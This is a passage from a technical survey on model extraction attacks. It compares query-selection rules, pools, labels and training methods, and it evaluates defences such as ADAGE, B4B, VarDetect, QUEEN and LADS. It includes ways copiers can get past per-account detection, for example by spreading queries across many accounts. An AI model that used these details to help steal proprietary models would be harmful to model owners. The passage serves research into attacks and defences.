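where s is the cosine similarity between two copies' vectors, k runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant, which Luan and colleagues set to 0.5. The loss falls when the two copies of an image move together and when copies of different images move apart. With 256 images in a batch, each copy has one partner to approach and 510 copies of other images to avoid.

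Luan and colleagues made the copies by randomly cropping and resizing the images, mirroring them, changing their colours and sometimes converting them to greyscale. An encoder trained in this way should place the brighter dog close to the original and the cat farther away, because no combination of these changes turns a dog into a cat. A spread-out selection in this space is therefore more likely to include different kinds of object.

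SimCLR trains without labels, so its loss pushes apart even images of two different dogs. Images of dogs end up close together only if the encoder has learned features they share, which depends on the training images and the alterations applied to them. The resulting space may separate inputs by properties that don't affect the victim's output, such as the background, or place inputs close together that the victim classifies differently because of their colour. A rule that favours large distances will use queries on whatever differences the space retains.

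Equilbey tested how much the distance measure matters by running k-center on one pool of 2,000 MNIST digits with eight different measures. Four of them used no labels: distances between raw pixels, pixels scaled to unit length, 50 principal components of the pixels, and 128 features from a random network. With 20 seed labels and 128 chosen ones, k-center was less accurate than random choice under all four.

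The other four distances came from networks trained on 100 to 20,000 labelled digits outside the pool. For each distance, Equilbey measured the share of pool images whose nearest labelled image showed a different digit. After k-center selection, this share was 40% with random features, 30% with pixels, 29% with features learned from 100 labels and 17% with features learned from 20,000. A copier would rarely have 20,000 labels from another source. The results still show that the victim's answer to a query can be a poor guide to its answer for a nearby image when the distance is unrelated to the classes.

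### K-center on frozen pretrained features

Experiments in ordinary active learning can provide the comparison missing from SSLExtraction, although their labels come from datasets instead of a victim model. *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport* gives every selection rule the same frozen features and trains only a linear classifier on them. The encoders are SimCLR and DINOv3, a self-supervised network pretrained on a very large collection of web images. The table shows percent accuracy with 10 and 60 labels, averaged over ten runs.

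| Dataset and encoder | Random, 10 | K-center, 10 | K-medoids, 10 | Random, 60 | K-center, 60 | K-medoids, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, DINOv3 | 47.1 | 64.8 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 |
| STL-10, SimCLR | 38.3 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 67.0 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 38.4 | 44.4 | 51.8 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| SVHN, SimCLR | 26.1 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 63.5 |

K-center can work at tiny budgets. On STL-10 with DINOv3, it had the highest accuracy of all seven rules at 40 and 50 labels. But it failed on the Physics and CS graphs, where the copier used an encoder with random weights.

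The benefit of spread also depends on the encoder. With ten labels on STL-10, k-center beat random choice by 17.7 points with DINOv3 but by only 6.1 with SimCLR. So the effects of selection and representation do not simply add up, and SSLExtraction's gain of 3.5 points might have been larger or smaller with a different encoder.

With more labels, the encoder mattered more than the selection rule. At 60 labels, replacing SimCLR with DINOv3 raised the accuracy of random choice by 18.4 points, while with DINOv3, k-center's lead over random choice shrank to 5.6 points. Random choice with DINOv3 was far more accurate than any rule with SimCLR, the best of which reached 69.1%.

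On SVHN, k-center was 10 points behind random choice with 10 labels and 18 behind with 60. Genç's encoder brought the smaller gain on this dataset, so the features may reflect the colour and style of the house numbers more than the digits. K-medoids used the same features and was slightly ahead of random choice at 60 labels, which suggests that k-center's tendency to pick extreme inputs also contributed to the gap.

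K-center also did badly on brain recordings, where the task was to tell imagined or actual movements of the left hand from those of the right, and guessing would give about 50%. With ten labels, k-center reached 62.9% on one dataset and 54.6% on another, while random choice reached 74.4% and 77.2%. On microscope images of stomach tissue, k-center was slightly ahead, at 77.0% against 74.2%, though both results varied by several points between runs.

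In *MedCAL-Bench*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used 14 pretrained encoders to choose medical images for labelling but trained a different network on the chosen images, so the encoder could affect the result only through the selection. They tested seven selection rules, including farthest-point sampling and a method they call Coreset, on seven datasets.

No rule was best on every dataset, and random choice beat some of the rules on each one. With a suitable encoder, all but one of the rules could beat random choice on every dataset. For outlining organs and lesions, the best rule was to run k-means and choose the image nearest each cluster centre. The same kind of rule did best on the graphs. For classification, the best rule balanced an image's similarity to the pool against its difference from the images already chosen.

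The choice of encoder made a large difference for outlining. With 2% of the spleen images labelled, the seven rules' average score for overlap between the predicted and true outlines ranged from 35% to 60% across encoders. The largest DINOv2 model did worse than a smaller one on both the spleen and the heart, so a bigger encoder was not always better.

The differences between encoders were small for classification, which is closer to the extraction experiments. If the same holds when copying a classifier, most of the 14 to 18 points that SSLExtraction gains from a better encoder come from building the surrogate on that encoder rather than from choosing better queries.

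## How much does query selection matter next to the pool, the labels and the training?

The SSLExtraction results suggest that a pretrained encoder can save more queries than a good selection rule. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that published attacks owe most of their success to the data the copier starts with, and that the threat is often exaggerated.

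### The data the copier already has

Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by its data from the same source as the victim's training set, its data from elsewhere, and its rule for choosing queries. Published attacks tend to differ in all three, so one attack may outperform another for reasons unrelated to its query rule.

The baseline copier has a random part of the victim's training set, without the labels, and queries the victim with only those inputs. There are two victims, and both return soft labels. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other, a BERT model, judges how two sentences are logically related (MNLI). The table gives accuracy in percent.

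| Model | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, 10% of the training set | 79.21 | 77.85 |
| Surrogate, 50% of the training set | 92.09 | 81.94 |
| Victim | 95.54 | 83.64 |

They then added queries from other sources, such as images of house numbers or random noise, until the total equalled the size of the victim's training set. The extra queries improved the surrogate by up to 50% when added to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but by at most 1.4% when added to half of it.

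Outside data can help because a classifier often behaves similarly on related and unrelated inputs. If the victim's decision boundary is a single straight line, two data points anywhere along it are enough to copy it. If the boundary bends outside the region that matters, a copier who doesn't know where that region lies has to map the bends too, which takes six or ten points in Shafran and colleagues' examples. They tested this by modifying the victims to give plausible but wrong answers to low-confidence inputs. Outside queries then became much less useful, and some surrogates did worse than the baseline. The effect was weaker for text, where even unrelated sentences share many words with the task.

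The choice of outside data also matters a lot. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using several pools. The surrogate reached 18.4% accuracy with photographs of faces, 36.9% with house numbers and 88.8% with CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10. No selection rule in the earlier comparisons had an effect that large.

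### Does the victim provide more than labels?

Shafran and colleagues also trained the baseline surrogate on hard labels and on the dataset's true labels. Accuracy was nearly the same as with soft labels, and training was no faster with the victim's answers. They conclude that the victim is just one possible labelling service.

Soft labels did help when the copier had little relevant data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set plus random images, they raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10%, the gain was only 1.25 points. This may explain why soft labels helped so much in *ActiveThief*, where all the queries came from an unrelated pool.

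A victim's labels can also be better for training than the dataset's own. Jagielski and colleagues copied an ImageNet classifier that its owner had first trained on a billion Instagram images. They trained 200-layer surrogates on 10% of ImageNet. With the victim's soft labels, the correct class was among the surrogate's top five predictions for 84.8% of test images, compared with 83.5% with ImageNet's own labels. The soft labels let the surrogate benefit indirectly from the Instagram images, which the copier never had.

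If the victim only supplies labels, whether copying saves money depends on the price of each answer. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a commercial service would charge $2,000 to $2,400 to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. Compared with the higher price, an attack that needs 20 million queries saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.00012, while one that needs 3,000 saves money at any price below 80 cents. The 80-cent limit is too high, because even with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images the surrogate was 16 points less accurate than the victim.

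### The comparison with active learning

Shafran and colleagues also point to a discrepancy between model extraction and active learning. If the two problems are nearly the same, a strategy that copies a model with very few queries should also make ordinary labelling very cheap. One extraction paper reports copying a BERT film-review classifier with about 2,000 queries, but the best active-learning methods they cite improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7% with 5% of the dataset labelled and up to 5% with 10% labelled. Shafran and colleagues take this as a sign that the extraction results mostly reflect access to good data.

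These figures aren't directly comparable, however, because 2,000 is the total number of queries used to make a copy, while the 5% and 7% are improvements from a better method. Random choice might have achieved most of the same result with those 2,000 queries. Extraction experiments that isolate selection show similar or smaller gains. For example, k-center's average lead over random choice in *ActiveThief* was 2 points. Results from both fields therefore suggest that selection has a modest effect.

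On three other image tasks, Shafran and colleagues tried both random choice and a learned policy for choosing queries. They again found that outside queries helped less when the copier had more of the victim's data. This supports their claim about data, but they did not test k-center or uncertainty sampling, or measure how much a copier could gain by choosing carefully from a fixed pool.

### Five factors in one experiment

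Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, varied several parts of an attack in one experiment. They trained three CIFAR-10 victims: a small network called SimpleNet and two copies of ResNet-34, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on ImageNet. They then trained 180 surrogates against each victim, one for each combination of three architectures, three pools, five budgets and four query strategies. The victims returned hard labels.

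The pools were CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (other photographs in the same ten classes) and images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The study examined five factors: the victim, the surrogate's architecture, pretraining, data quality, and the copier's budget and query strategy.

Tables from Oliynyk and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the factors, though they do not rank them themselves. Each row below shows the difference in fidelity, in percentage points, when one part of the attack changes. Unless the row says otherwise, the victim is the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the surrogate is a pretrained ResNet-18, and the queries are random CIFAR-10 images.

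| What changes | From | To | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | SimpleNet from scratch | pretrained ResNet-18 | +31.5 | +10.0 |
| Pool | generated images | CIFAR-10 | +16.2 | +17.6 |
| Pool | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | +11.0 | +6.3 |
| Selection from generated images | random | DeepFool, then k-center | +1.9 | +5.2 |
| Victim | SimpleNet | pretrained ResNet-34 | +1.4 | +2.4 |

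The first row combines architecture with pretraining, so it does not show which matters more. Increasing the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries raised fidelity by 8.5 points with CIFAR-10 images and 7.1 with generated ones.

The selection rule is a variant of the combined rule from *ActiveThief*. In each round, DeepFool shortlists twice as many images as the copier will send, and k-center picks which half to send. Averaged over the three victims, the rule raised fidelity by 0.4 points with 1,000 queries, 0.3 with 5,000, 4.5 with 10,000 and 2.8 with 20,000. Oliynyk and colleagues think that at low budgets the seed set may be too small for the surrogate to identify the most useful images.

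The gain at 10,000 queries looks valuable, because for two of the three victims, 10,000 chosen images gave higher fidelity than all 45,000 images in the pool. But each setting has only one reported figure, and the random baseline is erratic. For the pretrained victim, the baseline's fidelity fell from 72.1% to 69.2% as the budget rose from 5,000 to 20,000 queries, so the selection rule's leads of 5.0 and 4.5 points at the two larger budgets may partly reflect poor baseline runs. The gains were also smaller with real photographs. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with a budget of 10,000, Oliynyk and colleagues' best figures for non-random queries beat random choice by only 0.9 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 for CINIC-10. They do not say which of the three non-random strategies produced those figures.

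The victim's mistakes limit what any of these factors can achieve. When the victim was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a surrogate with the same architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries reproduced 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% of its wrong ones. Fidelity levelled off close to the victim's accuracy.

### Simple changes to training

In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) improved the training instead and kept selection simple. Their method, E³, draws queries from ImageNet and favours classes whose names are similar in meaning to the victim's class names. It compares the names with a language encoder before sending any queries, and needs no surrogate to rank the images.

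Most of the surrogate's training uses small, randomly cropped versions of the images, which makes it faster and reduces overfitting. E³ also softens the victim's probabilities with a *temperature* τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to one:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ (p₁^(1/τ) + p₂^(1/τ) + …).

At a temperature of τ = 10, the probabilities 0.989, 0.010 and 0.001 become 0.47, 0.30 and 0.24. The surrogate then has to learn how the victim ranks the unlikely classes as well as which class comes first. Zhu and colleagues prove that rescaling the victim's output probabilities this way gives exactly the same result as applying the temperature inside the victim, which the copier cannot do. Rescaling does not change hard labels, because a probability of zero stays zero.

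E³ reached 94.4% accuracy with 100,000 queries against a ResNet-18 victim for CIFAR-10. Marich, the active method described earlier, reached 90.7% with the same number of queries and took more than twice as long. On CIFAR-100, E³ reached 72.3% and Marich reached 69.5%.

Selection contributed very little to that lead. Choosing ImageNet classes by name raised accuracy by 0.37 points over random ImageNet images, about as much as results varied between runs. Random queries with E³'s training would therefore have beaten Marich by about 3 points. But 100,000 queries is twice the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and at that budget a random sample already covers most of what the surrogate needs, so this result is weak evidence about selection with a few hundred queries.

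### Training on the inputs the copier does not query

Most of the methods above ignore the pool inputs that the copier never sends, but *semi-supervised* training uses them too. Jagielski and colleagues applied MixMatch, which guesses labels for unlabelled images and trains on the guesses alongside the victim's answers. The copier had the victim's training images without labels and received soft labels for a small random subset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

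| Queries | CIFAR-10, queried images only | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | SVHN, queried images only | SVHN, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35 | 87.98 | 79.25 | 95.82 |
| 1,000 | 73.47 | 90.63 | 89.47 | 96.87 |
| 4,000 | 86.51 | 93.29 | 94.25 | 97.07 |

On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 250 queries with MixMatch gave a better surrogate than 4,000 without it. The victim models were 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 97.36% on SVHN.

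Training with MixMatch leaves less for a selection rule to gain. A rule that halves the number of queries needed for a given accuracy would raise accuracy by about as much as doubling the query budget. Between 1,000 and 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10, each doubling added an average of 6.5 points without MixMatch and 1.3 with it.

Jagielski and colleagues describe active learning and semi-supervised training as complementary, since a copier can choose the best inputs to query and train on the rest without labels. They did not test the two together. If a random set of queries misses a class, the labels MixMatch guesses for the remaining inputs would miss it too, so a small, well-chosen set could help MixMatch more than this estimate suggests.

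The pool also favoured MixMatch, because every image belonged to one of the victim's classes. Guessed labels are less meaningful for a pool like *ActiveThief*'s, where many photographs belong to none of those classes. On ImageNet, Jagielski and colleagues used a different semi-supervised method that trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. It raised top-five accuracy by 1.4 points for the larger surrogate and hardly at all for the smaller one.

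### Generated queries

A copier without a suitable pool can generate queries, and diversity then becomes part of the generator's training. Liu and colleagues average the surrogate's predicted probabilities over a batch of generated images. If α₁, α₂, … are the averages for each class, the generator learns to minimise

α₁ log α₁ + α₂ log α₂ + …,

which is lowest when the batch is evenly spread over the classes. With 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 victim that was 93.0% accurate, the surrogate reached 88.5% accuracy and 92.1% fidelity.

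Liu and colleagues argue that the diversity of the victim's answers matters more than how realistic the images are. Across their six query sources, more varied answers generally went with more accurate surrogates, although random noise drew more varied answers than images of house numbers and produced a worse surrogate. Their diversity loss does not ensure that the images differ, because it would be just as low for a batch of identical images if the surrogate gave every class equal probability.

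A pretrained generator avoids wasting early queries on noise. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) used Stable Diffusion and reached 52.1% fidelity on SVHN with 2,000 queries, over 16 points more than methods that train a generator from scratch. It searches for images that make the victim uncertain, then queries small variations of them, so it is closer to uncertainty sampling than to choosing spread-out queries. The search needs the victim's probabilities, although Thesia and Suthar describe a victim that returns only hard labels. Jagielski and colleagues reached 79.5% fidelity on the same task with 250 random queries from a pool of real images, using soft labels and ordinary training.

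### When the pool is fixed and labels are scarce

The sceptics' results show that a copier should first look for relevant data and a good training method. Once those are settled and the budget is fixed, only the choice of queries is left to improve. Selection can also be combined with the other improvements. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, selecting queries from generated images added 4.5 points at 10,000 queries, even though the surrogates were already pretrained.

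How much query selection is worth depends on the price per answer and the query limit. At $0.0001 per answer, halving a budget of 30,000 queries saves $1.50. A strict limit makes selection more valuable because the copier cannot buy more answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of deployed models in which some allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100. Unlimited access was also common, and most of the models could not be queried at all.

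At such small budgets, the benefit of selection depends on the method. The combined DeepFool and k-center rule gained almost nothing with 1,000 queries. On the Physics and CS graphs, k-means did better than random choice and k-center did worse, so the evidence for selection at small budgets mainly supports choosing representative queries.

The importance of relevant data is also a reason not to apply a spread-based rule directly to a mixed pool. If most of the pool is unrelated to the victim's task, the inputs farthest from everything else are likely to be unrelated too. A copier could first filter the pool for relevance and then spread the queries over what is left, as MeaeQ does for text.

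### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few of their results are comparable. They sort attacks by what the copier knows:

- the data: the victim's own, other data for the same task, unrelated data, or none;
- the answers: hard labels, probabilities, or explanations of the predictions;
- the architecture: the same as the victim's or different.

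This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 scenarios, and they recommend comparing attacks only within the same scenario. No scenario has more than 11 papers, and a quarter of them have none.

Pretraining should also match, but 29 of the 47 papers do not say whether the surrogate was pretrained. SSLExtraction's comparison with *ActiveThief* has this problem. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend using the same test set and either the same victim or one of similar accuracy, and reporting both accuracy and fidelity. The query count should include any validation inputs that the victim labels. Papers should also test each new component separately. For a selection rule, this means replacing it with random choice and changing nothing else.

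Two attacks in the same scenario can differ too much for their results to show which selection rule is better. *ActiveThief* and *Army of Thieves* both used ImageNet photographs and hard labels, but their pools differed tenfold in size, and their results differ on whether entropy sampling beats random choice. A fair comparison of spread-out selection with uncertainty sampling therefore needs the same pool, seed set, number of rounds and training procedure for every rule, and repeated runs.

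## Can a model owner detect or penalise queries that cover the space?

The experiments so far mostly assume that the victim model returns its true output for every query. But the owner can see each account's queries, and several defences use them. These defences are based on the assumption that an ordinary customer has one task and queries a small region of the input space, while someone copying the model needs answers from all over it. If so, spreading queries out makes them more useful for copying but also easier to detect.

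### Do diverse queries copy better?

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, tested this assumption on graph models before building a defence on it. They used the ACM graph, which links 3,025 research papers in three classes. They compared a copier that queried random nodes from its part of the graph with one that queried nodes from the same *communities*, groups of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest. The random queries gave higher accuracy and fidelity, whether the victim returned class probabilities, embeddings or two-dimensional projections of the embeddings.

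The "diverse" copier in this experiment chose its queries at random, so the result is independent evidence that diversity helps only in the sense that random queries do better than a narrow set. That fits the earlier objection to near-duplicates. The experiment does not show that spreading queries out further than chance would improve the copy, and k-center needs that improvement to beat the random baseline.

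### Answers that get worse as coverage grows

ADAGE divides the victim's training graph into communities, 300 of them for ACM, and computes the average embedding of each. Every query counts towards the community whose average is nearest. If an account has touched a share τ of the communities, ADAGE swaps the probability of the top class with that of a randomly chosen class, with probability

ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(10·(1 − 2τ))).

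When the victim returns embeddings, ADAGE adds random noise to them instead. That idea comes from an earlier defence for encoders, which Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, designed for services that sell embeddings. B4B uses a hash function that tends to put nearby embeddings in the same one of 4,096 buckets. If an account has filled a share c of the buckets, the noise has standard deviation

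σ = λ·(exp(ln(α/λ)·c/β) − 1),

with λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8, so that σ reaches 1 at 80% coverage. The table applies both formulas.

| Share covered | ADAGE: chance of a swap | B4B: noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.00003 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 99.8% | 1.0 |

Dubiński and colleagues found that embeddings become useless for the tasks they tested at a σ of roughly 0.5, which an account reaches at about 76% coverage. In their tests, 50,000 queries for a single image task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled 80%.

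Both defences made the copies much worse. On ACM, with 226 queries, ADAGE cut the surrogate's accuracy from 85–89% to 30–37%, about what guessing among three classes would give. On the Physics co-authorship graph, with about 2,600 queries, accuracy fell from about 93% to 51–57%. To test B4B, Dubiński and colleagues copied an encoder and then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the copy's embeddings. The table gives that classifier's accuracy in percent.

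| Queries used to copy the encoder | No defence | B4B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 65.2 | 35.7 |
| 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| 100,000 web images (LAION-5B) | 64.9 | 41.0 |

Under B4B, doubling the number of ImageNet queries made the copy worse, because the later answers were mostly noise.

Honest users lost little accuracy in these tests. B4B lowered accuracy by less than one point for users who needed embeddings for one task. ADAGE lowered it by 0.4 to 3.1 points for users who stayed within one community, depending on the victim's architecture. Users who asked about five communities lost another one to two points.

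Since the penalty depends on coverage, a copier using k-center should reach the steep part of the penalty curve after fewer queries than one who chooses at random, though this is inferred from the formulas, not measured. The formulas also imply that ADAGE does little against very small budgets. With 300 communities, 100 queries can touch at most a third of them, so even the last answer has at most a 3.4% chance of being swapped. In the label-flipping test on graph models, the k-means copier lost little accuracy even at a flip rate of 10%. The owner could use fewer communities, but ordinary users would then also cover a larger share of them.

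### Detectors that compare distributions

Other defences look for unusual patterns in an account's queries. PRADA, an early example, raises an alarm when the distribution of successive queries deviates from a normal distribution. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) reported that PRADA detected 100% of the earlier extraction attacks with no false positives. Those attacks used synthetic queries, such as random points or slightly altered images, so the result is little evidence that PRADA would detect queries selected from a pool of real photographs. Detectors have since failed to flag some query sets drawn from natural data.

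*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a detector called VarDetect and tests it against the selection rules of *ActiveThief*, including k-center. VarDetect is *stateful*, meaning that it keeps a record of an account's recent queries instead of evaluating each one separately.

1. Before the service opens, the owner trains an encoder to place the victim's training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another.
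2. VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and computes their embeddings.
3. It compares these with the embeddings of the training images, using the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

   ‖ average of φ(u) over training images − average of φ(q) over recent queries ‖,

   where φ maps each embedding to a longer vector, so that the averages also reflect the shape of the two distributions.
4. If the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

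In one test, the owner automatically blocked any account that set off the alarm. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent. The figures without a defence are for 100,000 queries.

| Victim | Random, no defence | Random, blocked | K-center, no defence | K-center, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.6 | 10.0 | 82.3 | 10.0 |
| Traffic signs | 85.7 | 7.4 | 86.6 | 5.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.9 | 15.4 | 82.8 | 15.3 |

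VarDetect stopped k-center and random choice equally well. Both copiers drew their queries from ImageNet, whose photographs look nothing like house numbers or traffic signs, and VarDetect responds to that difference. The test therefore doesn't show whether a detector can recognise queries by how spread out they are.

Pal and colleagues report whether each type of user set off an alarm at a given threshold, rather than detection and false-alarm rates. At a threshold of 0.5, all three types of attack set off alarms on every victim, and neither type of honest user set off any. Halving or doubling the threshold caused errors. At 0.25, honest users who sent related images from classes outside the training data, such as unfamiliar traffic signs, set off alarms on two of the three victims. At 1.0, the ImageNet queries went undetected on two of the three. The text gives the threshold for the blocking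 test as 0.25 but the table's caption gives 0.5, so it is unclear whether that test used a threshold that causes false alarms.

### QUEEN and the centre of each class

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage separately for each class and gives the most weight to typical inputs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues based this weighting on an experiment in which training on inputs near their class's centre gave a better classifier than training on inputs far from it. This fits Hacohen and colleagues' results for small budgets.

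QUEEN maps the victim's features to a plane and finds the centre of each class there. A query at distance D from the centre of its predicted class gets the sensitivity score

s = ½ · erfc((D − d̄) ÷ d̄),

where d̄ is the average distance of that class's training inputs from the centre, and erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The score is 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at distance d̄. Queries beyond d̄ do not count towards coverage, and neither do queries that fall within a small radius r of one already counted. The account's coverage of the class is

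(r² ÷ d̄²) × (sum of s² over the counted queries).

Once the coverage count exceeds a threshold, QUEEN returns false probabilities meant to push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. For inputs far from the centre, it distorts the probabilities starting with the first query but leaves the top class unchanged. Farthest-first traversal favours outliers, so a copier using it might add little to the coverage count but still receive distorted soft labels.

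In tests of QUEEN on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 natural-image queries, the defence reduced the accuracy of a surrogate trained directly on the returned probabilities from 87.4% to 10.0%, the level of guessing. With hard labels, the surrogate's accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 81.2%. Across all the attacks that Chen and colleagues tried, including some designed to undo the distortion, the best surrogate still reached 84.2%, 3.2 points lower than without the defence. The victim's own accuracy for its users fell by 2.7 points, from 92.7% to 90.0%, so the owner lost almost as much accuracy as the strongest attacker. Most of the selection experiments described earlier used hard labels, against which QUEEN is weakest.

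### Honest users with broad needs

A coverage penalty cannot distinguish someone copying the model from a customer who needs answers about the whole space, such as a company labelling a large and varied archive. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that users with highly diverse queries may face stronger penalties, though they expect such users to be rare. It is unclear from their test of five communities how much such a customer would lose.

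ADAGE's way of counting could also penalise customers with narrower needs, because one stray query marks a community as covered, just as a thousand would. As described, the count never goes down, so a customer whose interests change over several years would gradually start to receive wrong labels. Xu and colleagues outline a measure that also accounts for each community's size and number of queries, which would reduce the problem with stray queries.

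It is also doubtful that copiers of language models need broad coverage. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic of large copying campaigns that used many accounts and targeted a few valuable abilities, including reasoning and coding. A copier with an aim this narrow may look like an ordinary customer with one task.

### Coverage divided among many accounts

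All the defences above track each account separately, so they can miss coverage that a copier divides among several accounts. To make this harder, B4B transforms the embeddings differently for each account, for example by shuffling their coordinates. The transformed embeddings are as useful to a single customer as the originals, but a copier needs extra queries and computation to combine embeddings from different accounts.

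In tests, the defence still reduced the copied encoder's usefulness when the attacker split queries between accounts. With 50,000 queries from each of two accounts, a classifier using the copied encoder reached 39.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.0% for 100,000 queries from one account and 68.1% with no defence. Splitting 100,000 queries among six accounts lowered accuracy to 26.6%.

ADAGE uses similar transformations for embeddings but is less effective. On ACM, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 53.8% with two accounts to 70.7% with twenty. Xu and colleagues argue that the attack is not worthwhile, because combining the answers took 162 to 1,107 times as much computing as training the model from scratch. But those ratios correspond to 0.9 and 6.15 hours of work, so training from scratch took only about 20 seconds. If the model were expensive to train, the same number of hours might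 not deter an attacker.

Diao and colleagues' method, LADS, protects generative models without trying to identify copiers. A generative model uses random numbers to produce each answer. LADS sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and sets the random seed from the bucket and how many prompts the account has already sent from that bucket. Each account's answers keep their original distribution and remain independent of one another. But when two accounts each send, for example, their third prompt from the same bucket, both answers use the same random numbers. A copier who combines the accounts therefore collects less varied training data.

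Suppose a copier has K accounts that each send T prompts. Without LADS, the upper bound on the gap between the surrogate's training loss and its expected loss on new data shrinks as 1/√(KT). With LADS, the corresponding part of the bound shrinks only as 1/√(NT), where N is the number of buckets the copier uses and is assumed to be much smaller than K. If 50 accounts all use one bucket, that part is about seven times as large as it would be without LADS.

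In the experiments, small language models learned from the answers of Qwen3.5, a much larger model. The table gives the small models' accuracy in percent on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks.

| Test and surrogate | Before copying | Copied without LADS | Copied with LADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
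| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the improvement from copying, so the copier kept more than half of it. Diao and colleagues expect LADS to work less well when a copier's prompts fall into many buckets, because fewer of the answers then share random numbers. It should therefore be least effective against the broad querying that ADAGE and B4B penalise.

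These defences do little to protect an ordinary classifier. Its answers normally involve no randomness for LADS to control, and an owner cannot scramble class labels for each account without making them useless to customers. For victim models that return labels or probabilities, Xu and colleagues suggest verifying users' identities and either charging more or requiring users to do more computation for queries that reveal more about the model.
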